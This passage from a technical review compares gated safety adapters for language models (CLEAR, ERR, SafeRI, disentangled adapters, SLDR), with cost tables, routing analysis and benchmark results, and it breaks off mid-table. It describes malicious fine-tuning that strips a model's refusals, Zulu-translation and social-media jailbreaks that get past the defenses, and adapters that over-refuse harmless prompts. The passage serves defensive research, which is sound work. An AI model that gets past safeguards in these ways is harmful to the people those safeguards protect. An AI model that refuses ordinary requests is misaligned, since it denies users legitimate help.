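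The margin $m$ is the target gap between the harmful and harmless scores. *CLEAR* reports a margin of 0.7 for one of its Gemma models. In the example, the gap is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, so the loss is $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. Training then raises the harmful score and lowers the harmless score. If they reached 0.85 and 0.15, the gap would be 0.7 and this loss would stop changing them.

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so it would also be zero for scores of 1.0 and 0.3. CLEAR relies on the classification loss to move the harmless score closer to zero. The gap can also stay well below the margin, as in Qwen models, where safe and unsafe scores differed by less than 0.25 on average.

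Pairs with a small or reversed gap count more in the total loss. CLEAR computes each pair's weight from $e^{\beta(g_s - g_u)}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the batch contains another harmless prompt, with a score of 0.7. Its gap from the harmful prompt is only 0.1, so the loss for that pair is 0.6. If $\beta$ were 5, the new pair would have a weight of 0.88 and the earlier pair 0.12, so the new pair would dominate the update. The total loss would be 0.55, compared with a plain average of 0.40.

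In an experiment on Gemma, a gate trained with only a classification loss let through more harmful answers and caused more over-refusal than the full version, which suggests that the additions help. But the two versions differ in the weighting of prompt types, the pairwise loss and a penalty on the adapter, so the comparison can't show how much the pairwise loss contributed.

### What CLEAR's adapter learns

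CLEAR's adapter trains only on unsafe prompts with safe target answers, which may be refusals, redirections or general safety advice. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{adapter}} = \text{average of } -\log P(\text{safe answer} \mid \text{unsafe prompt})\ +\ \lambda_{\text{L2}}\lVert \Delta W\rVert^2$$

where $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is the adapter's full update. The second term discourages large updates. It matters more here than in an ordinary adapter, because a large update can compensate for low gate scores on harmful prompts, and the same large update would then act on any harmless prompt with a similar score. Removing this term from the Gemma model made its safety and GSM8K results slightly worse.

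During training, the gate's score for each prompt sets the adapter's strength. A harmful prompt therefore contributes less to the adapter's training while the gate's scores are still uncertain. The gate and the adapter are trained together, so the adapter must also adjust as the scores change.

Harmless examples train the gate but not the adapter, so the adapter never learns to answer ordinary questions at high strength. If the gate scores a mathematics problem at 0.9, the model applies nearly the full update, which might do little or might cause a refusal. CLEAR depends on the gate to give such requests low scores.

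### The cost of the extra pass

CLEAR's adapter acts in every layer, including those before the gate's layers. The model first processes the prompt with the adapter off to obtain hidden states from the unmodified backbone. It then processes the prompt again with the adapter at the chosen strength and writes the answer.

A language model normally stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache from the gate's pass helps little here, because the adapter changes the value projections, which makes the cached values wrong for any score above zero. For a 200-token prompt with a 400-token answer, the model already processes 600 tokens, and the extra pass adds as many as 200 more, an increase of up to a third. For a 10,000-token document with a 200-token answer, the work nearly doubles. The actual increase is somewhat smaller, because the gate's pass can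 stop after the last layer that the gate uses. *CLEAR* reports no measurements of the delay.

Other designs keep the cache. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) uses adapters that switch on partway through the text and affect only later tokens. The keys and values of earlier tokens remain valid, so the model doesn't have to process those tokens again. Unlike CLEAR's, however, these adapters can't change how the model has represented the request.

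CLEAR's training costs, each measured on a single NVIDIA GH200 processor, were as follows.

| Model | Training | Time (hours:minutes) | Memory | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 5:08 | 92.3 GB | 8.03 billion |
| | Always-on adapter | 3:18 | 34.3 GB | 3.41 million |
| | CLEAR | 5:09 | 40.5 GB | 5.51 million |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Full fine-tuning | 2:50 | 43.8 GB | 2.61 billion |
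| | Always-on adapter | 1:48 | 25.9 GB | 1.60 million |
| | CLEAR | 3:55 | 23.5 GB | 2.26 million |

CLEAR used about half the memory of full fine-tuning, but training took as long on Llama and 38% longer on Gemma. Compared with an always-on adapter, CLEAR took 56% longer to train on Llama and more than twice as long on Gemma, though the paper calls the increase modest. Part of this increase may come from CLEAR's smaller batches rather than its gate. CLEAR processed four examples at a time, while the always-on adapter processed 16, and smaller batches usually use the processor less efficiently.

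### Where the designs differ

In ERR and CLEAR, the gate's score sets the adapter's strength on a continuous scale. *SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an on-off gate for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. After each token, a linear classifier uses the last layer's hidden state to estimate whether the answer is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the adapter switches on at full strength for a fixed number of tokens, and the count restarts each time the estimate exceeds the threshold again. The model has already computed the current token's probabilities by the time the classifier gets its input, so the adapter can take effect only from the next token.

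| | ERR | CLEAR | SafeRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the gate | Hidden state after layer 12 | Average over three layers | Last layer's hidden state |
| Gate output | Continuous, with a floor of 0.01 | Continuous, no floor | On or off |
| When the gate decides | During the pass over the request | Once, before the answer | At every token |
| Adapted layers | 16–31 of 32 | All 32 in Llama | Selected layers |
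| Training | Gate first, then adapter | Gate and adapter together | Gate first, then adapter |
| Harmless requests in adapter training | Yes, but with little effect when the gate is closed | No | No |

Separate training is simpler to reason about. Ma and colleagues justify it differently from Chua and colleagues, arguing that it keeps the classifier from adapting to text generation and the adapter from learning its own rule for when to act. CLEAR shows that joint training doesn't have to end in the collapse that ERR warns of. During its training, the average score rose for unsafe prompts and fell for safe ones. Two features probably help. The labels directly penalize a low score on a harmful prompt, whatever the adapter does, and the adapter's loss includes no harmless examples, so the gate can't reduce that loss by closing on them. Collapse is a greater risk when the gate learns only from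 the quality of the final answers.

Ma and colleagues train their adapter on a different kind of example. They take an unsafe answer, cut it off just before the first clearly risky token, and add a short transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. They train the adapter only on the transition and continuation, so it learns to redirect an answer midway. CLEAR's adapter isn't trained to do this because its target answers are safe from the first token. Ma and colleagues' method depends on someone choosing the right place to cut. Cutting too early makes the gate open on answers that would have stayed harmless, while cutting too late lets some harmful text through before the adapter acts.

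## Safety adapters kept separate and used on demand

A gated adapter inside a layer changes the hidden states that all later layers use. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps its safety modules outside the backbone. The modules take the backbone's hidden states as input but never change them.

The design is a compromise between two common arrangements, a separate moderation model and safety fine-tuning. Developers can update a separate moderation model at any time, but running one as large as the main model doubles the computation. Safety fine-tuning adds no computation when the model answers, but developers have to retrain the main model to change its safety behavior.

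### A classifier that reuses the backbone's hidden states

One module classifies text as safe or unsafe. Krishna and colleagues tried three versions of it:

- a linear probe on the hidden states of one layer
- a stack of small feed-forward layers, which receive hidden states from every layer of the backbone
- a side network, which is a miniature transformer with hidden states one sixteenth as wide as the backbone's and half as many attention heads. It also receives the backbone's hidden states at every layer.

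They tested these on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On AEGIS2.0, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, the side networks had an AUROC of 0.93 or 0.94, compared with 0.88 to 0.92 for the linear probes. Full-size copies of the backbones, fine-tuned as classifiers, reached 0.90 to 0.94. The side networks therefore did about as well as the full-size classifiers, while adding less than 1% to the backbone's computation. They still don't separate safe from unsafe prompts perfectly, so any threshold will produce some false alarms or some misses.

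### An adapter that changes the output

A second module makes the answers safer. Before a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, it computes a score for the token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The safety module computes its own logits from the backbone's hidden states, and the system mixes the two sets:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big[\lambda\, z_{\text{backbone}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{adapter}}\big]$$

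- $z_{\text{backbone}}$ and $z_{\text{adapter}}$ are the two sets of logits.
- $\lambda$ is the backbone's share, from 0 to 1. The adapter's strength is $1-\lambda$, which corresponds to the gate score in other designs.

Suppose an answer can start only with "Sure" or "Sorry." The backbone's logits for the two words are 3 and 1, and the adapter's are 0 and 4. With $\lambda = 1$, the probability of "Sorry" is 12%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixed logits are 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability rises to 73%. With $\lambda = 0$, it is 98%. A developer can change $\lambda$ at any time without retraining.

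Two versions of this adapter worked reasonably well. The first is another side network, which Krishna and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 0.5$ to learn a correction to the backbone's logits. The second is a copy of the backbone's last two layers, with low-rank adapters trained only in the copy. The original layers and the copy receive the same hidden states and produce separate logits.

The backbone was Zephyr-7B, which its developers had trained to follow instructions but not specifically to be safe. The researchers trained both versions with DPO on human preferences between pairs of answers. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary always-on adapter on the same data.

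### Alignment only for flagged prompts

The full system combines the two modules. If the classifier marks a prompt as safe, the system sets $\lambda$ to 1 and uses only the backbone's logits. If the classifier marks it as unsafe, the system sets $\lambda$ to 0 and uses only the adapter's.

The table compares the adapters with and without the classifier. MT-Bench is a set of conversations in which another model grades the answers from 1 to 10. A lower StrongREJECT score means a safer model. The JailbreakBench column shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the model handled safely. For the rows without a classifier, MT-Bench and StrongREJECT scores marked "about" come from percentages in the paper.

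| Model | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT | JailbreakBench | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 | – |
| Always-on low-rank adapter | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 | none |
| Copied layers, no classifier | about 6.5 | not reported | about 0.08 | not reported | 6.3% |
| Copied layers with classifier | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 | 7.3% |
| Side network, no classifier, $\lambda = 0.4$ | about 6.4 | not reported | about 0.32 | not reported | 0.7% |
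| Side network with classifier | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 | 1.7% |

Confining the safety update to two copied layers did little on its own to protect conversational ability. The copied layers kept 92% of the MT-Bench score, compared with 90% for the always-on adapter. With the classifier, there was no loss on MT-Bench, and the MMLU loss was 1 point, compared with 5 for the always-on adapter. There is no MMLU score for the copied layers alone, so it is impossible to say how much of this difference is due to the classifier.

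The classifier also missed some harmful prompts. Adding it to the copied layers raised the StrongREJECT score from about 0.08 to 0.11. If the prompts it missed were typical, it missed roughly 6% of harmful prompts. On JailbreakBench, this version was less safe than the always-on adapter.

When the classifier marks a question as safe, only the backbone's logits matter, and the researchers always picked the most probable token, so the answer should be the same as without the side network. The side network version lost 2.5 points on MMLU, or about 350 of 14,000 questions, so the classifier must have flagged at least that many harmless questions. Some of these false alarms may come from MMLU's sections on virology and security studies.

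Krishna and colleagues don't compare their adapters with a simpler system that refuses every flagged prompt. The MMLU results allow a partial comparison, because the side network and copied-layer versions use the same classifier. Refusing every flagged question would lower the score by at least the 2.5 points that the side network version lost. The copied-layer version lost only 1 point, so it must have answered some wrongly flagged questions correctly, which is a good reason to use an adapter instead of a fixed refusal.

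The side network's safety scores need more caution because some of the apparent safety may come from poor writing. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless answers, and the full system uses the side network at $\lambda = 0$. Without the classifier, the network's conversational quality fell quickly when $\lambda$ was below 0.4. A harmless prompt that the classifier flags by mistake will also get a poor answer.

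The backbone's hidden states are the same whether or not the adapter is used, so the whole system needs only one pass over the prompt, whereas *CLEAR* needs two. The measured delay was somewhat larger than expected from the operation counts. On batches of 1,000-token inputs, a side network increased the running time by 5% and the copied layers by 7%, though Krishna and colleagues had not optimized either implementation for speed.

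These results show that a classifier can remove much of the capability loss from a safety adapter, at least in one 7-billion-parameter model. They provide little evidence about reasoning. MT-Bench includes a few mathematics and coding questions, but the paper gives only overall scores and reports no separate test of either skill.

### Layers that raise refusal and layers that lower it

In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a conditional adapter to repair a model that has lost its safety. They consider a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data. A malicious customer mixes harmful requests and answers into ordinary training examples, so the fine-tuned model does the customer's task well but also answers harmful requests. The company wants to restore refusals without losing the new skill.

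SLDR (Selective Layers Recovery and Dynamic Routing) first scores each layer of the original model with LARF's formula. It tests the model on harmless requests that contain dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill time," while strengthening and weakening the layer by 10% and by 20%. For each size of change, it subtracts the refusals with the layer weakened from the refusals with it strengthened and divides by that size. The larger result is the layer's score, which is positive if strengthening the layer raises refusal and negative if it lowers it. LARF looked only for the layer with the most positive score, while SLDR also selects the one with the most negative score.

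In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the five layers with the largest effects were as follows.

| Layer | Score |
|---|---|
| 13 | +200 |
| 12 | −185 |
| 10 | +180 |
| 8 | −170 |
| 15 | +135 |

Layers 12 and 13 are adjacent but have opposite effects. A diagnostic that scales a whole block at once would add these effects together and could miss both. The negative scores also fit the earlier experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, where adding layer 5 to the strengthened block sharply reduced refusals.

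The score takes the maximum, which works for positive layers but understates the effect of negative ones. Suppose a model refuses 90 requests when a layer is 10% stronger and 120 when it is 10% weaker. Dividing −30 by 0.1 gives −300. If the counts at 20% are 95 and 115, the result is −100. The score is then −100, even though the effect at 10% is three times as strong. Layers 8 and 12 also have similar scores, so combining the two measurements differently could change which layer SLDR trains.

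The other weakness is that all the test requests are harmless. Strengthening a layer that helps the model understand that "kill time" is innocent would reduce refusals, so the layer would get a negative score. Such a layer might not affect refusals of harmful requests, though Zhang and colleagues describe negative layers as suppressing refusal. Measuring the scores on harmful requests as well would help distinguish layers that suppress refusal in general from layers that help the model recognize harmless requests.

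### The recovery adapter and its router

After the customer's fine-tuning, SLDR freezes the attacked model and trains a low-rank adapter in the two chosen layers on 100 harmful prompts with safe responses. The adapter has rank 32 and covers the query, key and value projections. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 1.2 million trainable parameters.

A router then decides whether to use the adapter for each prompt. It needs a set of harmful and a set of harmless reference prompts, and works in three steps:

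1. Run the prompt through the model with the adapter on, take the last token's hidden state at the most positive layer, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute its average cosine similarity to the harmful references and subtract its average similarity to the harmless ones.
3. If the result is above zero, answer with the adapter on. Otherwise, answer with the adapter off.

The calculation is simpler than it looks. For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity is the inner product, so the router's score is

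$$S(x) = u(x) \cdot (\bar u_{\text{harmful}} - \bar u_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $u(x)$ is the prompt's scaled hidden state and each $\bar u$ is the average over one reference set. The difference between the averages is a refusal direction computed from scaled activations. The router is therefore a linear classifier that measures how far a prompt points along this direction, and it needs no training of its own.

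Like SafeRI's gate, the router only switches the adapter on or off, with no intermediate strengths.

Measuring all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B took 22 minutes, and a developer has to do it only once per original model. Routing added 0.017 seconds per prompt, or 5.5%, when the model wrote 64-token answers. The percentage should be higher for longer prompts and lower for longer answers, since the router runs only once per prompt.

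### Safety and task accuracy after recovery

The main experiments used 1,000 training examples (700 for AlpacaEval), 10% of them harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as unsafe. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks and includes BDS, a competing defense that learns to give harmful examples less weight during the customer's fine-tuning.

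| Task | Harmful score: attacked / BDS / SLDR | Task score: attacked / BDS / SLDR |
|---|---|---|
| SST2, sentiment of movie reviews | 11.4 / 1.6 / 0.0 | 92.43 / 91.63 / 92.43 |
| AGNEWS, topics of news articles | 14.3 / 2.1 / 0.1 | 83.00 / 81.50 / 83.00 |
| GSM8K | 12.3 / 1.7 / 0.0 | 72.10 / 75.60 / 72.10 |
| AlpacaEval, general instructions | 4.7 / 4.0 / 0.2 | 74.81 / 73.08 / 74.52 |
| HumanEval, after training on code | 11.8 / 3.0 / 0.1 | 59.76 / 63.41 / 59.76 |

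SLDR removed almost all unsafe answers on this test. It also worked on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral was damaged the most, and SLDR reduced its harmful score from 49.4 to 0.1. When all 1,000 training examples were harmful, SLDR kept the score for Llama-3.1-8B at 0.2, compared with 36.7 without a defense.

The mathematics and coding scores were the same with and without SLDR, most likely because the router left the adapter off for all or nearly all of these problems. If so, the scores show that the router correctly classified GSM8K and HumanEval problems as harmless, but not how the adapter itself affects mathematics or code.

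Leaving the attacked model unchanged also preserves any damage from the customer's fine-tuning. Five of the six other defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested scored higher than SLDR on GSM8K, at 73.7% to 76.7%. Some of those defenses change the fine-tuning itself or retrain the whole model afterward, so they may preserve or recover some mathematical ability that SLDR cannot. Zhang and colleagues report no GSM8K score for the original Llama model, so the total loss from fine-tuning and repair is unknown. BDS's advantage on HumanEval is six problems out of 164, which could easily be chance.

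Attacks unlike the safety data were much harder to stop. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the answers were unsafe with SLDR, compared with 66.8% for both the attacked and the original model. For hand-written jailbreaks from social media, SLDR lowered the score from 18.2 to 15.5, still above the original model's 12.9. The paper doesn't report how many of these failures occurred because the router missed the prompt and how many because the adapter failed to handle it. The researchers also didn't test prompts written specifically to fool the router.

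### What the choice of layers contributes

Zhang and colleagues trained the recovery adapter in different layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, after malicious fine-tuning on SST2.

| Layers with the adapter | Qwen harmful score | Qwen accuracy | Mistral harmful score | Mistral accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (attacked model) | 3.2 | 94.61 | 49.4 | 95.18 |
| Most negative only | 0.8 | 94.95 | 0.0 | 94.84 |
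| Most positive only | 0.2 | 94.72 | 0.2 | 94.95 |
| Both | 0.2 | 94.61 | 0.1 | 95.07 |
| Other layers | 0.9 | 94.61 | 0.2 | 94.95 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that training both layers is essential. On Qwen, training only the most positive layer made the model as safe as training both. On Mistral, every choice of layers, including layers other than the selected two, removed nearly all unsafe answers. The accuracy differences are less than half a point, and the router would hide most of the damage from a bad choice of layers.

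A better test would leave the adapter on for every prompt and compare the task scores for different layers. The existing results show that two layers are enough for a strong repair, which keeps the adapter small, but not that the signed score is needed to find those layers.

### What routing contributes

The evidence for routing is stronger. In a version of the experiment with 1,500 training examples, Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B in two setups, one where the adapter was on for every prompt and one where the router controlled when it was on.

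| Task | Adapter always on: harmful score | Adapter always on: accuracy | Router: harmful score | Router: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.1 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 93.0 |
| AGNEWS | 0.1 | 72.7 | 0.3 | 84.3 |

Routing raised accuracy by 1.6 points on movie reviews and 11.6 points on news articles, while unsafe answers increased by at most 0.3 points. Even an adapter in only two layers can therefore considerably reduce accuracy on a harmless task if it is always on. As in the experiments by Krishna and colleagues, switching the adapter off preserved ability better than confining it to a few layers did.

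At least part of the accuracy loss on news articles is probably due to over-refusal. In a separate test, the researchers lowered the router's threshold until every AGNEWS article got the adapter, and the model refused 14.5% of them. This model had trained on SST2 instead of AGNEWS, so the refusal rate can't be subtracted directly from the accuracy loss, but the two are about the same size.

At the default threshold, the router separated AGNEWS articles from harmful requests perfectly. That is an easy test, because news articles differ from harmful requests in form as well as content. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest, would be a better test. Requests for security code would also be a better test than HumanEval's short functions, because they are more likely to cause false alarms.

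Neither paper tested reasoning models or problems that need long solutions. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Both systems turn the adapter on or off based on the prompt alone, so if a competition problem were wrongly flagged as unsafe, the adapter would stay on for the entire solution. In the design by Krishna and colleagues, the adapter would determine every token of the reasoning, and a single mistake could make the answer wrong. Running SLDR's adapter on every GSM8K and HumanEval problem would take little compute and give a first measure of this risk.

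## Whether a closed gate leaves the model unchanged

SLDR's router can switch its adapter off completely, which is probably why the repair left the GSM8K and HumanEval scores unchanged. ERR and CLEAR have continuous gates, which usually weaken the adapter's effect without removing it. Chua and colleagues argue that ERR can still leave harmless requests unaffected, and call this property "conditional zero alignment tax."

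### The zero-tax argument

The argument has two conditions: the gate score $g$ is zero and the safety floor $\epsilon$ is zero. ERR's equation then becomes

$$y = Wx + (0 + 0)\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx = Wx$$

The algebra is correct, and it extends from one matrix to the whole model. When the adapter's strength is zero, the first adapted layer receives the same input as in the backbone and produces the same output. The next layer therefore also receives the same input, and so on up to the final probabilities. This is true however large or badly trained the adapter is. Full fine-tuning and always-on adapters do not guarantee unchanged outputs.

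If the gate gives a harmful request a score of zero, the model answers exactly as it would have without the adapter, so the new safety training has no effect. ERR and CLEAR start from instruction-tuned models that already refuse many harmful requests, so a miss doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

The argument applies to reasoning only if the gate score is zero on reasoning problems, the floor is zero, and a single decision based on the prompt remains right for the whole answer.

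### How nearly a gate can close

ERR and CLEAR both compute the gate score with a sigmoid:

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $u$ is the output of the gate's small network, which can be any number. The score approaches zero as $u$ becomes more negative but never reaches it.

| Network output $u$ | Gate score | Strength with ERR's floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.129 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0167 |
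| −10 | 0.000045 | 0.010045 |

Training pushes less and less on a score that is already low. For a harmless request, the slope of the classification loss with respect to $u$ is equal to $g$, so at $u = -5$ it is only 0.0067. (Computers do round very small numbers to zero. In the 16-bit format FP16, this happens to a sigmoid when $u$ is below about −17.)

The second premise is false for ERR as Chua and colleagues trained it, because their floor keeps about 1% of the adapter's strength active on every request. The zero-tax argument applies to a version of ERR with a different setting, for which the paper reports no results.

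A developer could satisfy both premises exactly by removing the floor and setting every gate score below some cutoff, such as 0.05, to zero. Harmful requests that score below the cutoff would then lose the little protection they had.

### Why a small leak may not matter

A model that always picks the most probable token gives the same answer until some other token overtakes the favorite. Suppose the backbone's two highest logits are $z_a$ for token $a$ and $z_b$ for token $b$, and the leak changes them by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$. Token $b$ overtakes token $a$ only if

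$$\delta_b - \delta_a > z_a - z_b$$

Suppose the adapter at full strength would raise the logit of token $b$ by 3 relative to that of token $a$. The effect is roughly proportional at small strengths, so a 1% leak through the gate raises $b$'s relative logit by about 0.03. That is enough to make the model pick $b$ instead of $a$ if the backbone's logits for $a$ and $b$ are 7.00 and 6.98, but far too little if they are 7.0 and 6.2.

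Rounding errors give an idea of what changes of this size do. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats. Changing the format typically moved a logit by about 0.026. On the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, 59 of 100 GSM8K answers differed between the formats. The median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the answers split, compared with 5.9 in matched answers that stayed the same. Rounding errors built up through the layers in both groups, so whether an answer changed depended mainly on how close the top two logits were.

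One changed token can alter all the text generated after it. On Qwen2.5-3B, switching formats changed 19% of GSM8K answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Du and colleagues point out that such changes can largely cancel out in the average accuracy.

A 1% leak could therefore change many individual answers and still have almost no effect on a benchmark score. But unlike rounding errors, a leak could systematically favor wrong answers, because the safety adapter shifts the model's activations on every prompt in directions it learned from safety data. If those directions favor refusals or short answers, the changes won't cancel out.

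### Measuring the leak

ERR's Mistral model scored 5.6 points lower on GSM8K than its backbone. Either the 1% leak does more harm than its size suggests, or the gate gave some of the problems much higher scores. The published results can't distinguish these explanations, but a simple experiment could. It would run the same problems through the model three times:

- with the adapter's strength set to zero
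- with the strength set to 0.01, which is the floor alone
- with the strength that the gate chooses

The difference between the first two runs is the loss in reasoning ability caused by the floor, and the difference between the last two is the loss caused by the gate opening. The evaluator should also record the gate score for every problem, since an average can hide a few high scores.

Rounding would add noise to this comparison. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the computing setup changed the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on over 90% of MATH500 problems in the 16-bit format BF16, but on only 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic. If the three runs used 32-bit arithmetic and an otherwise identical setup, nearly every difference between them would come from the adapter.

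The runs use the same problems, so the evaluator can compare them one problem at a time. Let $n_{\text{lost}}$ be the number of problems that only the backbone solves and $n_{\text{gained}}$ the number that only the adapted model solves. McNemar's test, which Du and colleagues also use, computes

$$\frac{(n_{\text{lost}} - n_{\text{gained}})^2}{n_{\text{lost}} + n_{\text{gained}}}$$

If losses and gains were equally likely, a value above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. On 1,000 problems, 60 losses and 40 gains lower accuracy by 2 points and give a value of 4. With 110 losses and 90 gains, accuracy also falls by 2 points, but the value is only 2, so the drop could easily be chance.

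A more sensitive test would give both versions the backbone's own solution and compare the probabilities that they assign to each next token. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small strength $s$, it is approximately

$$D \approx \frac{s^2}{2}\,\text{Var}(v)$$

where $v$ is the rate at which each token's logit changes with the adapter's strength, and the variance weights each token by its probability under the backbone. The divergence grows with the square of the strength, so an adapter at strength 0.2 changes the probabilities about 400 times as much as one at 0.01. The floor is therefore a smaller worry than harmless prompts with moderate gate scores.

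### CLEAR's routing test

*CLEAR* tests its gate on the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest. It counts a gate score above 0.5 as a decision to use the adapter, and compares the shares of safe and unsafe prompts that score above this threshold. It also compares the gate with two separate classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and PromptGuard. *CLEAR* concludes that its gate achieves a favorable balance between the two shares with a much smaller network.

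The comparison with PromptGuard adds little. PromptGuard is designed to detect attempts to override a system's instructions, and it flagged nearly every XSTest prompt, including the safe ones. *CLEAR* acknowledges that this happened because the test doesn't match PromptGuard's purpose. Llama Guard 3 is the relevant comparison because it is also meant to separate harmful from harmless content.

The larger problem is that the test applies a threshold to the gate's output, but CLEAR doesn't when the model answers. It scales the adapter by that output instead, so a safe prompt can pass the test and still get the adapter at nearly half strength.

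### Good ranking with a half-open gate

*CLEAR* also reports the AUROC of its gate on four Qwen2.5 models. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful prompts scoring above a threshold against the share of harmless prompts scoring above it, for every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores and not on their size. Two invented gates, each with three harmful and three harmless prompts, illustrate this.

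| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Gap between averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Gate B | 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Gate A ranks the prompts perfectly, but it applies the adapter to harmless prompts at an average of 87% of the strength it uses for harmful ones. Gate B makes a ranking error and leaves one harmful prompt almost unprotected. However, its average strength on harmless prompts is only about 5% of its average on harmful ones, so it comes much closer to leaving the model unchanged on harmless prompts.

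CLEAR's gates on the smaller Qwen models may resemble gate A. The last column of the next table is an estimate that assumes the averages for safe and unsafe prompts are on opposite sides of 0.5 and equally far from it.

| Model | AUROC | Gap between averages | Estimated strength on safe prompts, relative to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.78 | 0.09 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 | 0.07 | 86% |
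| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.09 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.96 | 0.24 | 62% |

The assumption is reasonable because the training data have about as many safe as unsafe prompts, and a gate that can't separate two equal groups does best by scoring every prompt near 0.5. However, *CLEAR* gives the gaps for these models but not the averages, so the assumption could be wrong. If unsafe prompts averaged only 0.10 on the smallest model, safe ones would average about 0.01, and the adapter would be nearly off for them.

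Ranking improved considerably from the 0.5B model to the 3B model, but the gap hardly changed, so the scores seem poorly calibrated. A gate is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the prompts that score 0.6 are harmful. A calibrated gate that ranked prompts as well as the 7B model's would give most of them scores close to 0 or 1. Assuming for simplicity that the log-odds for harmful and harmless prompts each follow a bell curve, its gap would be about 0.67, nearly three times the measured 0.24.

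The gate's network therefore has more information about which prompts are harmful than its scores show. A steeper function from $u$ to $g$ could widen the gap without changing the ranking. The adapter would then need retraining or rescaling, because it was trained with the compressed scores and would otherwise act too strongly on harmful prompts.

Despite the small gaps, none of the four models' GSM8K scores changed by more than 1.1 points. The gate may give mathematics problems much lower scores than it gives the safe prompts in the diagnostic, or the adapter may do little harm to Qwen's mathematical ability. A comparison with an always-on adapter would help distinguish these explanations, but *CLEAR* does not include one for these models.

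### Which prompts the tests used

None of these diagnostics measured gate scores on reasoning problems. The routing test used XSTest, and *CLEAR* describes the prompts behind the AUROC figures only as safe and unsafe. It reports no gate scores for GSM8K or MMLU, although it claims to preserve ability on both.

XSTest is not a good substitute for testing the gate on mathematics problems. Its safe prompts are short questions with alarming words, so they're a demanding test of whether the gate opens unnecessarily in response to vocabulary. A mathematics problem has harmless vocabulary but differs from the gate's training prompts in other ways, such as length and format.

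Classifiers of this kind can fail on unfamiliar prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of seven instruction-tuned models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were almost always more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but their accuracy fell sharply on other datasets. The table shows the results for two of the models, using probes trained on data whose harmful half came from BeaverTails.

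| Model | Same datasets | Dolly, harmless | HarmBench, harmful | AdvBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

The Dolly column matters most for the zero-tax argument because Dolly consists of ordinary instructions. Across all seven models, the probes classified between 5% and 21% of these instructions as harmful. On the safe part of XSTest, the false alarm rate was 40% to 80%.

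Wang and colleagues trace the errors to surface features. They rewrote harmful prompts to have innocent content but the same structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified 63 to 92% of the rewritten prompts as harmful. When they paraphrased the innocent versions to remove the typical phrasing of the harmful dataset, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The models recognized harmful prompts at least 96% of the time when asked directly, so they contained information that the probes did not use.

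These results don't carry over directly to CLEAR. The probes were trained on at most a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless examples, and the two kinds didn't resemble each other. CLEAR's gate trains on more than 260,000 examples, including harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which should make it rely less on style. Part of the collapse may also come from the fixed threshold at which Wang and colleagues report accuracy, since Lee and colleagues found that scores can shift together while the ranking stays good. With a continuous gate, however, an upward shift is itself a problem, because it strengthens the adapter on every harmless prompt.

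### When a gate costs more than it saves

*CLEAR* doesn't report how its gate scores mathematics problems, but its ablations (experiments that change one part of a method at a time) provide indirect evidence. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy of Gemma-2-2B-it with different gates. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so one percentage point is about 13 problems.

| Version | GSM8K | Change from original |
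|---|---|---|
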